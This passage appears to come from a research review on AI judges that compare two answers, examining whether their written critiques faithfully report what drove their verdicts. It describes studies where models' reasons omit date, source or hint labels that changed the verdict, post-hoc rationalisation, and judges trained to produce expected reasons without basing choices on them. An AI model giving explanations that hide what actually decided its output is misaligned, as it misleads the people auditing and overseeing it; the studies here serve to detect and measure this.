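*The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, reached a similar result. It tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash with date and source labels, and neither judge acknowledged the labels in any condition. GPT-4o's shifts for date labels are the same in both papers, 30 points on ELI5 and 16 on LitBench, so they should probably count as one result, not a replication.

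### What the two rates measure

Marioriyad and colleagues define the shift in their text as the share of verdicts that change when the labels swap places, but in their table captions as the difference in how often the judge picks the first answer under the two arrangements. The tables must use the second definition, because they contain negative numbers and a share can't be negative.

In the earlier paper, GPT-4o chose the first answer in 72 of 100 pairs when that answer had the 2025 label, and in 42 when it had the 1950 label. This 30-point difference equals the number of pairs on which the judge followed the newer label, minus the number on which it followed the older one. The number of changed verdicts could therefore be anywhere from 30 to 86. It is 30 if the judge never followed the older label, and 86 if it followed the newer label on 58 pairs and the older one on 28.

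A shift near zero is harder to interpret for the same reason. If a judge follows the "male" label on ten pairs and the "female" label on ten others, the shift is 0 even though the labels changed 20 verdicts. The gender results therefore show no consistent preference, but they don't show that the judges ignored gender. Small shifts may also be due to chance. A shift of 6 points could come from ten pairs moving one way and four moving the other, which is weak evidence of a preference.

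The acknowledgment rate covers all reasons, including those for pairs on which the label made no difference. On ELI5, Qwen mentioned the date in 114 of 200 reasons. The verdict followed the newer label on at least 32 pairs, which account for 64 reasons, but all 114 mentions could belong to other pairs. On LitBench, the verdict followed the "educated" label on at least 74 pairs, which account for 148 reasons, but only 26 of the 200 reasons mentioned education. So at least 82% of the reasons for those 74 pairs left out the label that had decided the verdict.

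Marioriyad and colleagues describe an ideal judge as one whose verdicts rarely shift and whose critiques acknowledge the label at a moderate or high rate. But if a label doesn't affect the verdict, a critique that omits it is entirely faithful. The shift and acknowledgment rates are informative mainly together, when a label clearly changes the verdict and the critique never mentions it.

Some of the labels may also be more relevant than the test assumes. An explanation of genes from 1950 would predate the discovery of DNA's structure, so a judge told the date has some reason to trust it less. Using the label could then be sensible, and the fault would be not mentioning it in the critique. This defence is weaker for stories, where a date or a degree is weak evidence of the text's quality.

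### Reasons that come after the verdict

The prompt in both papers specifies an object with two fields, the selected response and then the reason. If the judges followed that order, every reason came after the verdict. Marioriyad and colleagues call the reasons chains of thought, but they measured whether a judge names the label when justifying a decision it has already made. A judge that writes its critique first might mention the label more or less often.

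The prompt also includes a request for "a brief explanation of why this response is better", which encourages remarks about quality. A judge could follow that instruction perfectly without reporting that the date influenced it. Asking the judge which parts of the prompt affected its choice would test more directly whether it can report the label, although the question might lead it to mention a part that had no effect.

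The order of the fields doesn't establish whether the critique identifies what influenced Gemini 2.5 Flash's verdict, because the model can reason before its visible reply. The earlier paper doesn't report whether the model did so.

A critique that matches the verdict didn't necessarily contribute to it. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) compares judges that write the critique before the verdict with judges that write it after. In seven of eight settings, the critique and verdict agreed more often when the critique came after the verdict and so couldn't have affected it.

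### When different labels favour the same summary

*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) uses labels to test whether a judge's explanation changes along with its verdict. The judges were five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In most experiments, each judge compared 1,000 pairs of summaries, and the same language model wrote both summaries in a pair. Two people checked 100 pairs and declared ties on 94 and 92 of them, respectively, so a large preference for either side would be suspicious.

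There were five conditions:

- Blind shows no labels.
- Truth labels summary 1 "LLM" and summary 2 "TradML", meaning a traditional machine-learning system.
- Flip inverts those labels.
- Placebo adds badges that look credible but carry no information about quality.
- Reveal-After starts with the flipped labels, then gives the judge the true ones and lets it revise its verdict.

The names are slightly misleading. When a language model wrote both summaries, "TradML" was false even in the Truth condition.

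Tapwal and colleagues measure how far verdicts follow the labels with a score called label anchoring:

label anchoring = increase in the favoured outcome / (sum of the increases in all outcomes)

The possible outcomes are a win for summary 1, a win for summary 2 and a tie. The score compares how often each outcome occurs with how often it occurs in the Blind condition, and ignores decreases. The favoured outcome is a win for summary 1 in the Truth condition and a win for summary 2 in the Flip condition.

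With the ordinary judge prompt, called the baseline, all five judges scored 1.00 under true labels and about 0 under flipped ones. The table shows the percentage of the time each judge chose summary 1. These figures suggest that the judges were not trusting correct labels and resisting misleading ones, although the scores make it look that way.

| Judge | No labels | True labels | Flipped labels | Placebo badges |
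|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 54 | 100 | 80 | 96 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47 | 86 | 76 | 68 |
| Mistral-7B | 55 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 46 | 75 | 75 | 23 |
| Zephyr-7B | 51 | 100 | 100 | 92 |

Every judge moved towards summary 1 under both sets of labels. Under true labels, Gemma's share for summary 1 rose by 46 points, all in the favoured direction, so its score is 0.46 / 0.46 = 1. Under flipped labels the share rose by 26 points, but summary 2 is now the favoured side, so the score is 0 / 0.26 = 0. A judge that ignored the labels would also score 0, so the score can't distinguish it from a judge that picks summary 1 whenever it sees any label.

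Flipping the true labels changed how often Gemma chose summary 1 by 20 points and how often Llama did by 10, but made no difference for the other three judges. Two of those, Mistral and Zephyr, always chose summary 1 with both the true and the flipped labels, so a small effect could be hidden. Still, for most of these judges, the presence of labels seems to have mattered much more than which summary had which label.

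It isn't clear why summary 1 benefited. The judge may have favoured the first position once labels appeared, or the first verdict listed in the prompt, which was a win for summary 1. Tapwal and colleagues state that they randomised the order of the summaries, which should have cancelled out a simple position bias. In a single sentence, they also describe the labels in one of their flipped tests both as misleading and as fixed, with "LLM" on summary 1. If the judges saw the same labels in both conditions, the similar results would be expected.

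The anchoring score seems to have been applied unevenly. With a second prompt, which named four criteria for the judge to consider, all five judges again moved towards summary 1 under flipped labels, yet Qwen's anchoring score was close to 1 while others scored low. One table also lists summary 1 as the favoured side under flipped labels, which contradicts the definition in the methods.

The revision test may not isolate the effect of the labels. With the baseline prompt, between 76% and 85% of verdicts changed after the judge learned the true labels. But when Mistral saw only one set of labels, it chose summary 1 every time, whichever set it saw. Perhaps it treated the correction as a hint that its verdict was wrong. A control that asked the judge to reconsider without changing the labels would help distinguish this from an effect of the labels.

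### What happened to the explanations

For pairs on which the verdict stayed the same, Tapwal and colleagues compared the explanation written under labels with the one written without them. They converted each explanation into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured the distance between the two:

distance = (1 − cosine similarity) / 2

Identical explanations have a distance of 0. The paper reports average distances of about 0.75 to 0.81 and interprets them as substantial rewriting. But a distance of 0.75 requires a cosine similarity of −0.5, which would be strange for two explanations of the same pair of summaries. The paper also defines a second measure, the share of explanations that changed by more than a set amount, and the reported figures would make more sense as values of that measure.

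Another measure records whether an explanation is closer in meaning to a description of the favoured label or of the opposite one. Mistral's explanations matched the favoured label in about 43% of cases, Llama's in 25% to 35%, and the other three judges' in 10% or less. No comparable figure exists for explanations written without labels, so it's hard to say whether 43% reflects the label or just the way Mistral normally writes about summaries.

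Both the baseline prompt and the one with criteria ask for the verdict before the explanation. The paper calls the second a structured chain of thought and describes it as collecting notes and scores before the verdict, but its printed output format has no field for them. If the judges followed that format, their explanations under this prompt justified a verdict they had already given, as in the tests by Marioriyad and colleagues.

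Tapwal and colleagues report no confidence intervals. With 1,000 comparisons per judge, sampling error is only about 3 points, so the large movements in the table aren't noise. The greater uncertainty is whether other prompts, larger judges or tasks other than summarisation would give the same pattern.

### Fixing the evidence before scoring

Tapwal and colleagues also tested a method meant to stop a judge from inventing reasons for its verdict. In Proof-Before-Preference, the judge first writes notes on each summary's accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, supporting every note with a quotation. It can't edit the notes afterwards, and it uses only them to score each summary from 0 to 5 on each criterion. The total scores decide the verdict.

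The method almost removed the effect of labels. Gemma returned a tie on 937 of 1,000 pairs without labels, 925 with true labels and 923 with flipped ones. The baseline judges never returned a tie, although their prompt allowed it. The human checkers judged nearly every pair they checked to be a tie, so the method's verdicts were also more plausible.

However, a judge that always declared a tie would pass this test even more easily. The same test is also needed on pairs where one summary is clearly better, to check that the method still finds the winner. Tapwal and colleagues did compare language-model summaries with much weaker ones from traditional systems, and the judges nearly always chose the language-model summaries, but the paper doesn't report that result separately for Proof-Before-Preference.

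Padding one summary with redundant text shifted at most 2% of outcomes towards the longer summary under the method, compared with 4% to 11% for the baseline and 9% to 14% for the prompt with criteria. Naming criteria without fixing any evidence made the judges more susceptible to padding, perhaps because it can look like completeness.

Fixing the notes prevents the judge from rewriting its evidence to suit a verdict, but it doesn't guarantee that the evidence is neutral. The printed prompt still shows the labels while the judge writes its notes. In the bread example, the judge could quote answer A accurately, note the missing gluten, and never write the same note for answer B. The score would follow from the notes as the method requires, but the label would still have determined it. Hiding the labels until the notes are complete would prevent this.

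### The case against requiring a mention

Zaman and Srivastava argue that leaving a hint out of a written explanation does not prove that the model's reasoning is unfaithful. A model's internal computation involves many factors, and a written explanation has to leave most of them out. An explanation that omits one factor may be incomplete but still describe real steps towards the answer.

Three small models answered multiple-choice questions that included a hint, which was a professor's opinion, an answer hidden in the prompt's metadata, or black squares marking the suggested option. When a hint changed the answer, the models failed to acknowledge it in their reasoning at least 80% of the time. Most researchers would call reasoning unfaithful whenever it leaves out a hint that changed the answer.

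Zaman and Srivastava then replaced the silent reasoning with three dots. If the answer changed, the reasoning must have contributed to the original answer. The results varied greatly. The answer changed in 58 of 95 cases for Llama-3.2-3B with black squares on one dataset, but in 0 of 83 for Gemma-3-4B with the professor's opinion on another.

They also measured the direct and indirect effects. When the hint was a professor's opinion, reasoning that never mentioned the hint still raised the probability of the hinted answer after they moved that reasoning into a prompt without the hint. This held for all three small models on all three datasets. The direct effect was usually larger for the metadata hint, which gave the answer away, and the indirect effect was usually larger for the black squares. With the metadata hint, however, the reasoning from Qwen-3-32B, a reasoning model, made the hinted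 answer less likely.

A further test sampled many chains of thought for the same question to see whether at least one would mention the hint. The chance that Gemma-3-4B mentioned the professor's opinion at least once rose to almost 90% with 16 attempts, but more attempts made little difference for the other two hints. Zaman and Srivastava take the rise as a sign that single explanations are incomplete rather than false.

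This part of the evidence is weaker than it looks. Zaman and Srivastava used another language model to detect mentions. Judged against their own labels, only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, it missed 69% of the real ones, and it wrongly reported a mention in 11% of the chains that had none. If those errors were independent, 16 chains without a mention would produce at least one false report 84% of the time. The two other small models stayed below 50%, so the errors can't have been that common everywhere, but they could account for much of Gemma's rise. The tests with three dots are more reliable, because Zaman and Srivastava repeated them using only reasoning that contained no words from the hint and got similar results.

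Their objection fits the judge in the bread example, whose critique transmitted the label's influence to the verdict without naming it. It can't be used to defend the reasons in the two papers by Marioriyad and colleagues if those reasons came after the verdict, because the indirect effect was then zero. One could still call those reasons incomplete, since a "brief explanation" can't cover every influence. An answer may also be clear even if its clarity didn't decide the verdict.

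But when only the label changed and the verdict changed with it, the label is more than one factor among many. Someone who reads the critique to find out whether the judge relies on dates will miss the problem, whether the omission counts as unfaithful or incomplete. For an audit, the useful evidence is the result of swapping the labels. The critique can add to that evidence, but a critique that doesn't mention dates doesn't show that the judge ignored them.

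### Editing the critique

The direct way to find out whether a critique matters is to change it and see whether the verdict changes. *Reasoning or Rationalization?* (2026) comes close to this with LLaDA, a model that checks facts and fills in missing tokens in any order rather than left to right. The researchers held a wrong verdict in place and had the model write a justification around it. In 44% of cases, the justification contradicted the verdict and supported the right answer.

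They also tested the opposite direction, taking care to keep the justification from revealing the verdict, and found that LLaDA's verdict depended strongly on the quality of the justification. Yet the model usually settled on a verdict within its first few steps. These findings are compatible because an early preference can shape the justification, which can then strengthen or change the preference in later steps. An ordinary judge that has already written "A" can't revise it this way, so the 44% may not apply to such judges.

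Another approach edits the input to remove the fault the critique describes. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) does this for models that decide whether patients qualify for clinical trials. When a model rejected a patient, the researchers changed the medical record so that the stated reasons no longer applied. GPT-4.1 reversed its decision in only 65.0% of these cases, GPT-5 in 59.5%, and LLMMatch, another system in the test, in 48.9%.

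Some of the remaining rejections may have had valid reasons that the model hadn't listed, and the language model that checked the edited records could have made mistakes. Still, a doctor who fixed every problem listed in the explanation would often get the same rejection. A pairwise judge could be tested the same way by adding a sentence about gluten to answer A. If the judge still prefers B and its new critique cites A's tone instead, the omission probably didn't decide the original verdict.

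Editing a critique can mislead a researcher if the edits leave its conclusion in place. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) reports that models reading a finished chain of thought tend to follow its stated answer and pay less attention to the steps. When the models wrote their own reasoning, they rarely had the right answer after the first step and built up to it gradually. A researcher who corrupts the body of a critique but keeps "Overall, answer B is better" may therefore find that the verdict never changes. That would show that the judge copies the conclusion, but the body could still have helped the judge reach its verdict while writing the critique.

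Cutting the critique short has a similar problem. In *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026), five reasoning models produced 41% to 52% of their reasoning tokens after first reaching their final answer. If judges behave the same way, deleting the last third of a critique will often leave the verdict unchanged even when the judge relied on the first half. Cutting it at several points would show where the verdict becomes stable.

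A model's final answer can also contradict its written reasoning. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) put reasoning models under adversarial pressure to change their answers. On one dataset, when Qwen3-32B first gave in, its reasoning still reached the correct answer in 50.7% of cases, with an uncertainty range of 39% to 62%. In those cases, the pressure must have changed the final answer without changing the conclusion of the written reasoning. A judge model could similarly write a balanced critique and then choose an answer because it is labeled "expert".

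These tests covered fact-checkers, trial matchers and reasoning models, so the rates shouldn't be applied to judges that compare two answers, but the methods can still be used. For the bread example, a researcher could remove any sentence that names a winner, delete the criticism about gluten, and measure the probability of B again. As a control, the researcher could reword the criticism instead of deleting it. If the deletion lowers the probability from 0.92 to 0.60 and the rewording leaves it at 0.91, the criticism contributed to the verdict. Neither edit would explain why the judge criticized only one answer for the missing gluten. To learn that, the researcher has to move the date label to answer B and see whether the criticism moves with it.

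## Correct verdicts given for the wrong reasons

A judge can choose the answer that people prefer and still give poor reasons for its choice. Ideally, its critique would be true, match the reasons people gave, and report what caused the verdict, but a critique can have any one of these properties without the other two.

Suppose a shop asks for a description of a kettle in at most 50 words. Both answers are within the limit, but people miscount and write that they prefer answer A because answer B is too long. A judge that also chooses A might write any of these critiques:

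| Critique | What caused the verdict | True? | Matches people's reason? | Reports the cause? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Answer A mentions the colour." | Answer A came first | Yes | No | No |
| "Answer B is over the word limit." | Answer A came first | No | Yes | No |
| "Answer B gives the wrong price." | The judge misread answer B's price | No | No | Yes |

Swapping the answers would reverse the verdicts that came with the remarks about colour and length. The remark about the price is false, but it is faithful in the sense used in the previous section, because the judge would have decided differently if it had read the price correctly.

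Faithfulness is the hardest of these properties to check. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that researchers can't observe a model's decision process directly, so they rely on indirect tests whose results can vary with the task and the model. Most work on judges' reasons therefore measures whether those reasons match people's reasons, which is easier to check.

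Pairwise judging makes bad reasons easy to miss, because a judge that guesses is right half the time. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* contrasts this with mathematics, where models rarely reached the right answer through invalid steps. It also reports tests of judges on HelpSteer3, a set of preferences with written reasons from human experts. Flawed critiques accompanied 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts, 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, and 44% of those from a small model trained as a judge. A critique counted as flawed if it had too little in common with the human one, so some of these critiques may still have been true.

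### Matching reasons one to one

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, measure this overlap one reason at a time. (They are a different group from the Wang and colleagues who studied judgment distributions.) They used GPT-5 to split the experts' comments on 1,000 HelpSteer3 examples into single points. Each example has three to seven points, with an average of 4.4.

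GPT-5 is instructed to list specific problems and drop vague or subjective remarks. The human list therefore covers faults in the answers, but not cases where someone simply liked one answer better.

The judge lists five reasons in order of importance before it gives its verdict. Another model then compares the two lists and gives each possible match a score from 0 to 1. It can use each reason only once, and it looks for the set of matches with the highest total:

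rationale consistency = average over all examples of (total match score / number of human reasons)

The one-to-one rule prevents a broad reason, such as "B follows the instructions better", from counting as a match for several human reasons. But the formula counts only the human reasons that the judge found, so a judge with three matching reasons and two false ones gets the same score as a judge whose other two reasons are true.

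In one example, a user asks for "powerful ads" for a product called Tips, about playing a game in advance to relieve stress, with a "count limit 100". Answer A has four ads with hashtags. Answer B has labelled options under a heading that describes them as shorter than 100 characters. The experts chose B, and so did o3 and o3-mini, two OpenAI reasoning models from 2025.

| Experts' reason | Did o3 give it? | Did o3-mini give it? |
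|---|---|---|
| A never names the product | Yes | No |
| A uses hashtags, which don't suit ads | No | No |
| A's ads are longer than 100 characters | Yes | No |
| B leaves out the idea of playing in advance | Yes | No |
| Rationale consistency | 3/4 = 0.75 | 0/4 = 0 |

o3-mini's reasons were B's heading, emoji and clear labels. These remarks mostly describe B accurately, so the score of 0 comes more from a lack of agreement with the experts than from false statements. Still, o3-mini counted the heading's promise in B's favour, with no sign of having checked it.

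The experts' list is also open to dispute, because the user didn't say whether the limit was 100 words or 100 characters. Answer A has about 65 words in total. Its first ad has 95 characters without the hashtags and 119 with them. A judge that took the limit to mean words could reasonably reject one of the experts' reasons and would lose credit for it.

### What a score of 0.4 means

Wang and colleagues tested 19 models, and the best reached a rationale consistency of about 0.4. More accurate judges generally had higher consistency, but there were clear exceptions: o3-mini was about as accurate as o3, but its consistency was almost 50% lower. Gemini 3 Flash also matched Gemini 3 Pro in accuracy but had much lower consistency. These were leading models at the start of 2026, and newer ones may do better.

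A score of 0.4 means the judge found about two of every five points the experts had made. The judge's other reasons may still be correct. The human lists can combine comments from three people, so one careful person might miss many of the points too. Without a score for people on the same examples, it is hard to say how far the best models are from human performance.

The measurement seems stable. When Wang and colleagues replaced the matching model with DeepSeek-R1, the scores hardly changed. The models also ranked similarly on 207 creative-writing examples with different annotators (rank correlation 0.85).

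Wang and colleagues call the gap between accuracy and consistency "deceptive alignment", by which they mean only that a judge gives the right verdict for the wrong reasons. In AI safety, the term usually refers to a model that behaves as its developers want during training while it pursues a different goal. Nothing in the experiments suggests that o3-mini intended to deceive anyone.

### Rewarding reasons and verdicts together

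The same group also trained judges with a reward that takes the reasons into account:

reward = reason score × verdict score

The verdict score is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. A judge therefore earns nothing for good reasons with a wrong verdict, or for a correct verdict with no matching reasons. The reason score is average precision, a measure from research on search engines:

reason score = (sum of the precision at each matching reason) / (number of human reasons)

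The precision at a given reason is the share of the judge's reasons, up to and including that one, that match a human reason. Suppose there are four human reasons, and three of the judge's five reasons match. If the matches are in positions 1, 2 and 4, the score is (1/1 + 2/2 + 3/4) / 4 = 0.69. If they are in positions 3, 4 and 5, the score is (1/3 + 2/4 + 3/5) / 4 = 0.36. The judge thus learns to put the experts' reasons near the top. But a reason that doesn't match lowers the score only if a matching one follows it, so the judge could add false reasons at the end of its list without lowering its score.

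The table shows rationale consistency in percent before and after training.

| Judge | HelpSteer3 | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.1 | 23.9 |
| Trained on verdicts only | 21.1 | 16.8 |
| Trained on verdicts and reasons | 37.2 | 25.3 |

Training on verdicts alone made the judge's reasons less like people's. The share of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%. When the reward also covered reasons, that share fell to almost zero, although both trained judges earned almost the same reward for correct verdicts during training. Wang and colleagues suspect that the verdict-only judge often picks a winner first and then praises it. Alternatively, it may still compare the answers internally but no longer write the comparison down, since the reward doesn't require it.

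The rise from 25% to 37% was on examples similar to the training data. On creative writing, the gain over the untrained judge was only 1.4 points.

Compared with verdict-only training, rewarding reasons also raised the accuracy of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge from 84.9% to 87.1% on RM-Bench and from 75.7% to 82.0% on JudgeBench. A 14-billion-parameter judge gained 3.1 points on RM-Bench and 9.1 on JudgeBench.

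Wang and colleagues then used the larger judges to train a chatbot and tested it on Arena-Hard v2, which is graded by a language model. On creative-writing prompts, the chatbot scored 69.1% when its judge had learned from reasons and 62.0% when its judge had learned from verdicts alone. On hard general prompts, the scores were 21.2% and 19.1% respectively, with overlapping margins of error.

### Whether good reasons predict good training

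Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, ask whether a critique names the decisive reason for preferring one answer. In one of their examples, someone writes that a presentation went terribly. The better reply is kind and the other is clinical, but the judge prefers the kind reply because it uses bullet points. They call this spurious correctness and measure how common it is:

spurious correctness = (correct verdicts whose critique misses the decisive reason) / (all correct verdicts)

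They also report a fidelity score, the share of all verdicts that are correct and come with an acceptable critique. The table gives results for HelpSteer3 in percent.

| Judge | Accuracy | Spurious correctness | Fidelity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 78.1 | 5.6 | 73.7 |
| GPT-5-thinking | 76.0 | 11.7 | 67.1 |
| GPT-5-chat | 77.5 | 20.5 | 61.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.1 | 40.0 | 44.5 |
| RRM-32B | 74.7 | 59.0 | 30.6 |

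Gemini 3 Pro has an unfair advantage because it wrote the reference reasons and also decided which critiques matched them. It based the HelpSteer3 references on comments from human experts, but for the other two benchmarks it received only the label and wrote a justification to fit it. Agreement with those justifications is weak evidence of why people preferred an answer.

Thinking modes usually reduced spurious correctness, as they did for GPT-5, but DeepSeek-V3.2's rate rose from 24.9% without thinking to 29.5% with it.

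The rates also depend heavily on the method. Lai and colleagues report a spurious correctness rate of 12.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro on HelpSteer3, less than half the 26% reported in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*. A judge may often give the decisive reason but miss most of the experts' smaller points.

Lai and colleagues' main claim is that the quality of a judge's reasons predicts whether it will be useful in training. They trained the same 8-billion-parameter model separately with two judges of about equal accuracy, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B. The reward rose steadily in both cases, but the model's average benchmark score improved with Qwen3-14B and collapsed with RRM-32B, which more often gave correct verdicts for the wrong reasons.

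They then compared seven reward models. The average performance of the trained model had a correlation of 0.92 to 0.96 with the fidelity score, but only 0.22 to 0.38 with accuracy, depending on the benchmark used to score the judge. Most of this contrast comes from RRM-32B. The published figures for the other six models give correlations of 0.81 to 0.92 for the fidelity score and 0.65 to 0.81 for accuracy. The fidelity score is still the better predictor, but its advantage is much smaller and is based on only six models.

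Lai and colleagues also trained judges with a reward of 1 when the verdict was correct and the critique acceptable, and 0 otherwise. For Qwen3-14B, this reduced spurious correctness on HelpSteer3 from 40.0% to 29.2%, whereas verdict-only training raised it to 46.9%. A model trained with the resulting judge averaged 61.7% over eight benchmarks, compared with 59.4% for a model trained with the verdict-only judge. The largest gains were on WildBench and Arena-Hard v2, which use language models as graders. The two models tied on IFBench, a test of instruction following.

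### Learning from a small number of human critiques

Few preference datasets include written reasons. *EnGRICH* tries to get more out of the ones that do. Of its 60,000 training pairs, 12,000 have human critiques and the rest have only a label. One helper model learns from the human critiques to list the points that a good critique of any pair should cover. Another marks each point as matched, missing or incorrect in the judge's critique, which gives

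critique score = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

where m is the number of matched points, u the number missing and e the number incorrect. A critique that matches three points and omits two scores 6/8 = 0.75. If it gets those two wrong instead, it scores 6/10 = 0.60. This penalises some false statements, which rationale consistency ignores, but only if they concern a point on the list.

The judge gets no reward for a wrong verdict. For a correct one, its reward is 1 plus a weighted critique score, so a lucky guess is still rewarded. If every critique the judge samples for a pair leads to the wrong verdict, the judge rewrites one of them using the helpers' marks as hints, but it isn't told which answer is right. Training then uses the rewrite if it leads to the correct verdict.

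The researchers compared this with earlier methods on seven benchmarks. The table shows average accuracy in percent.

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9 | 63.1 |
| Verdicts only | 65.9 | 67.4 |
| Verdicts and rationale consistency | 65.9 | 66.6 |
| Verdicts and similarity to human critiques | 66.3 | 67.2 |
| EnGRICH | 69.2 | 70.3 |

In this test, the two earlier ways of rewarding reasons did at most slightly better than rewarding verdicts alone. Rationale consistency was at a disadvantage because it could use only the 12,000 pairs with human critiques, but the similarity method used all 60,000.

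It is also unclear how much of EnGRICH's gain comes from the human critiques. When the researchers used the helpers only on the 12,000 pairs with human critiques, Gemma's average fell to 67.4%, the same as with verdict-only training. The gain therefore depended on the other 48,000 pairs, where the helper wrote its lists without a human critique and learned from the labels which lists were useful. But accuracy rose as the researchers increased the number of human critiques from zero to 12,000, so the critiques seem to contribute.

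Another experiment tested the critiques by how much they helped two other models revise answers in mathematics, coding and general chat, rather than by comparing them to human critiques. EnGRICH's critiques improved the answers more than the other methods' critiques did, which suggests that they identified real faults more often.

### Valid reasons that people didn't give

Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*, object to reference reasons altogether, because a valid reason can differ from the reference and a reason that resembles it can rest on a false claim. Lai and colleagues accept that a strict comparison could penalise valid alternatives, but they consider this a minor problem in practice because strong models such as GPT-5-thinking usually agree with the references.

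Sun and colleagues instead score three qualities of a critique: whether its claims are sound, whether it covers the important issues, and whether its claims are enough to support the verdict. The overall score is the cube root of the product of the three scores, so high scores on two qualities can't offset a very low score on the third.

For the last quality, they assume the least favourable case that the critique leaves open. Suppose accuracy has a weight of 0.7 and clarity 0.3, and each is scored from −1 (B is much better) to 1 (A is much better). The critique shows that the accuracy score is at least 0.5 but doesn't mention clarity, so the clarity score could be as low as −1. The least favourable total is 0.7 × 0.5 − 0.3 × 1 = 0.05, which is above zero, so the critique supports a verdict for A. If it showed only that the accuracy score was at least 0.4, the least favourable total would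 be −0.02 and the critique wouldn't sufficiently support the verdict.

Compared with verdict-only training on the same data, this method raised the accuracy of a Qwen3-8B judge from 73.5% to 76.2% on RM-Bench. On JudgeBench, where the judge had to be right in both orders, accuracy rose from 48.3% to 52.0%. The method needs no human reasons, but it relies on a language model instead of experts to select the important issues.

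*ConsistRM* also works without human reasons. It rewards the critiques that are most similar to the judge's other critiques of the same input, so it favours stable reasons whether or not they are good.

### Better reasons or better decisions

All of these methods reward what the judge writes, so a judge might learn to write the expected reasons without changing how it chooses answers. Take two judges that prefer answer B in the advertising example. One counts the characters and rejects A for exceeding the limit. The other chooses B for its tidy layout, but writes that A is too long because it has learned that experts often mention limits. Both receive the same reward, and rationale consistency can't distinguish them.

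Some of the evidence fits this worry. Wang and colleagues' prompt asks the judge to predict which answer human experts will favour, which encourages it to anticipate their reasons too. When they rewarded only the reasons, the judge began to give verdicts that contradicted the reasons it listed, because it had learned to produce reasons for the reward without basing its verdict on them. Adding the verdict to the reward requires both to be correct, but it doesn't require the verdict to depend on the reasons. In Lai and colleagues' experiments, compared with verdict-only training, rewarding reasons reduced the 8-billion-parameter judge's spurious correctness on HelpSteer3 from 44.6% to 34.6%, while its accuracy barely changed, from 72.9% to 73.1%.

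The experts' reasons may not have caused their choices either. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) cites research in which people gave convincing reasons for choices whose outcomes the researchers had secretly manipulated. A judge trained on human reasons could therefore learn how people justify their preferences without learning what caused those preferences.

The gains on JudgeBench are the best evidence that the training changes more than the wording of the critiques. The benchmark's questions were not in the training data, and a judge that only wrote better reasons would not choose the right answer more often. The judges wrote their reasons before the verdict, so learning to look for specific faults could have improved the decision. But when two answers are close, a more accurate judge can still leave the deciding factor out of its written reasons.

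The editing test from the previous section could check Wang and colleagues' judges more directly. If a judge trained on reasons cites the missing name but prefers B just as strongly after a researcher adds "Tips" to answer A's ads, that reason had little effect on the verdict. Testing both this judge and a verdict-only judge on many pairs would show whether training on reasons had made the stated reasons more faithful.

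*RewardExplainer* (2026) is closer to this approach. It trains a model to explain another model's preferences, using feedback on how those preferences change when the answers change. The prompt instructs the explainer to list features that may have influenced the reward model, including shortcuts such as length, formatting or a confident tone, and not to explain which answer is really better. Each proposed feature must be one that a small edit could add or remove, so that a researcher can check whether it affects the preference.

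## What the judge's internal activations add

A verdict token shows which answer the judge chose, and a critique gives reasons that may not be the real ones. Anyone who runs an open model can record the computation that produces both. The model passes each token it reads or writes through a stack of layers, and each layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for that token. Activations are available before the judge starts its critique or writes its verdict, so they offer a check on both. In principle, they could show that a date label had already tilted a comparison towards answer B before the judge wrote anything about old-fashioned phrasing.

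### Reading activations and changing them

Most of this research uses the residual stream, the running list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to. A probe is a small classifier trained on such a list, h, usually with the formula

P(answer A is better) = sigmoid(w · h + b)

Here w holds one weight for each number in h, and w · h multiplies each number by its weight and adds the results. The researcher fits w and b on pairs with known labels and tests the probe on new pairs, without changing the judge. The weights also define a direction, and moving h along it raises the predicted probability.

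Researchers can also change the activations while the model runs. Steering adds a multiple of a direction to h. Ablation removes the part of h that lies along a direction, or switches off a component of the model. Activation patching copies activations from one run into another, for example from a run in which the answers appear in the opposite order. In each case, the model then finishes the run, and the researchers check whether the verdict has changed.

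A successful probe shows that a preference can be decoded from the judge's activations, and a successful intervention shows that an internal state can change the verdict, but even together they don't show that the judge used the decoded preference when it decided. For example, a probe can probably detect which of two kettle descriptions is longer, and strong enough steering will push the judge to either answer, but the judge may still not have used length when it compared them.

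### Probes against verdict tokens

*Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes* (Maiya, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares probes with verdict-token probabilities averaged over both orders. The judges wrote no critiques. After each pair, the researchers added a verdict such as "the more coherent summary is Choice 1", and made a second version ending in "Choice 2". They recorded the activations at the last token of each version and subtracted one from the other, which cancels what the two versions share, such as the topic. They also subtracted the average activation for each ending to remove the difference between the tokens "1" and "2" themselves.

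Their supervised probe learns from human labels. Their unsupervised probe takes the direction along which the differences vary most, assuming that the model's judgment is the main thing that varies. This doesn't determine which end of the direction means "better", so the developer needs other information, such as a few labelled pairs.

The models came from four families and had from 0.5 billion to 123 billion parameters. On datasets of text quality and common-sense reasoning, the unsupervised probes agreed with the labels better than the verdict tokens did for every model except the smallest. Supervised probes trained on 5,000 examples did even better, and they beat Gemma 2 judges fine-tuned on the same number of examples.

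The unsupervised probes also transferred well. One fitted to news summaries with Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.99 out of 1 at choosing the more consistent ending for a short story. This could mean the probe had detected a general representation of "better" inside the model.

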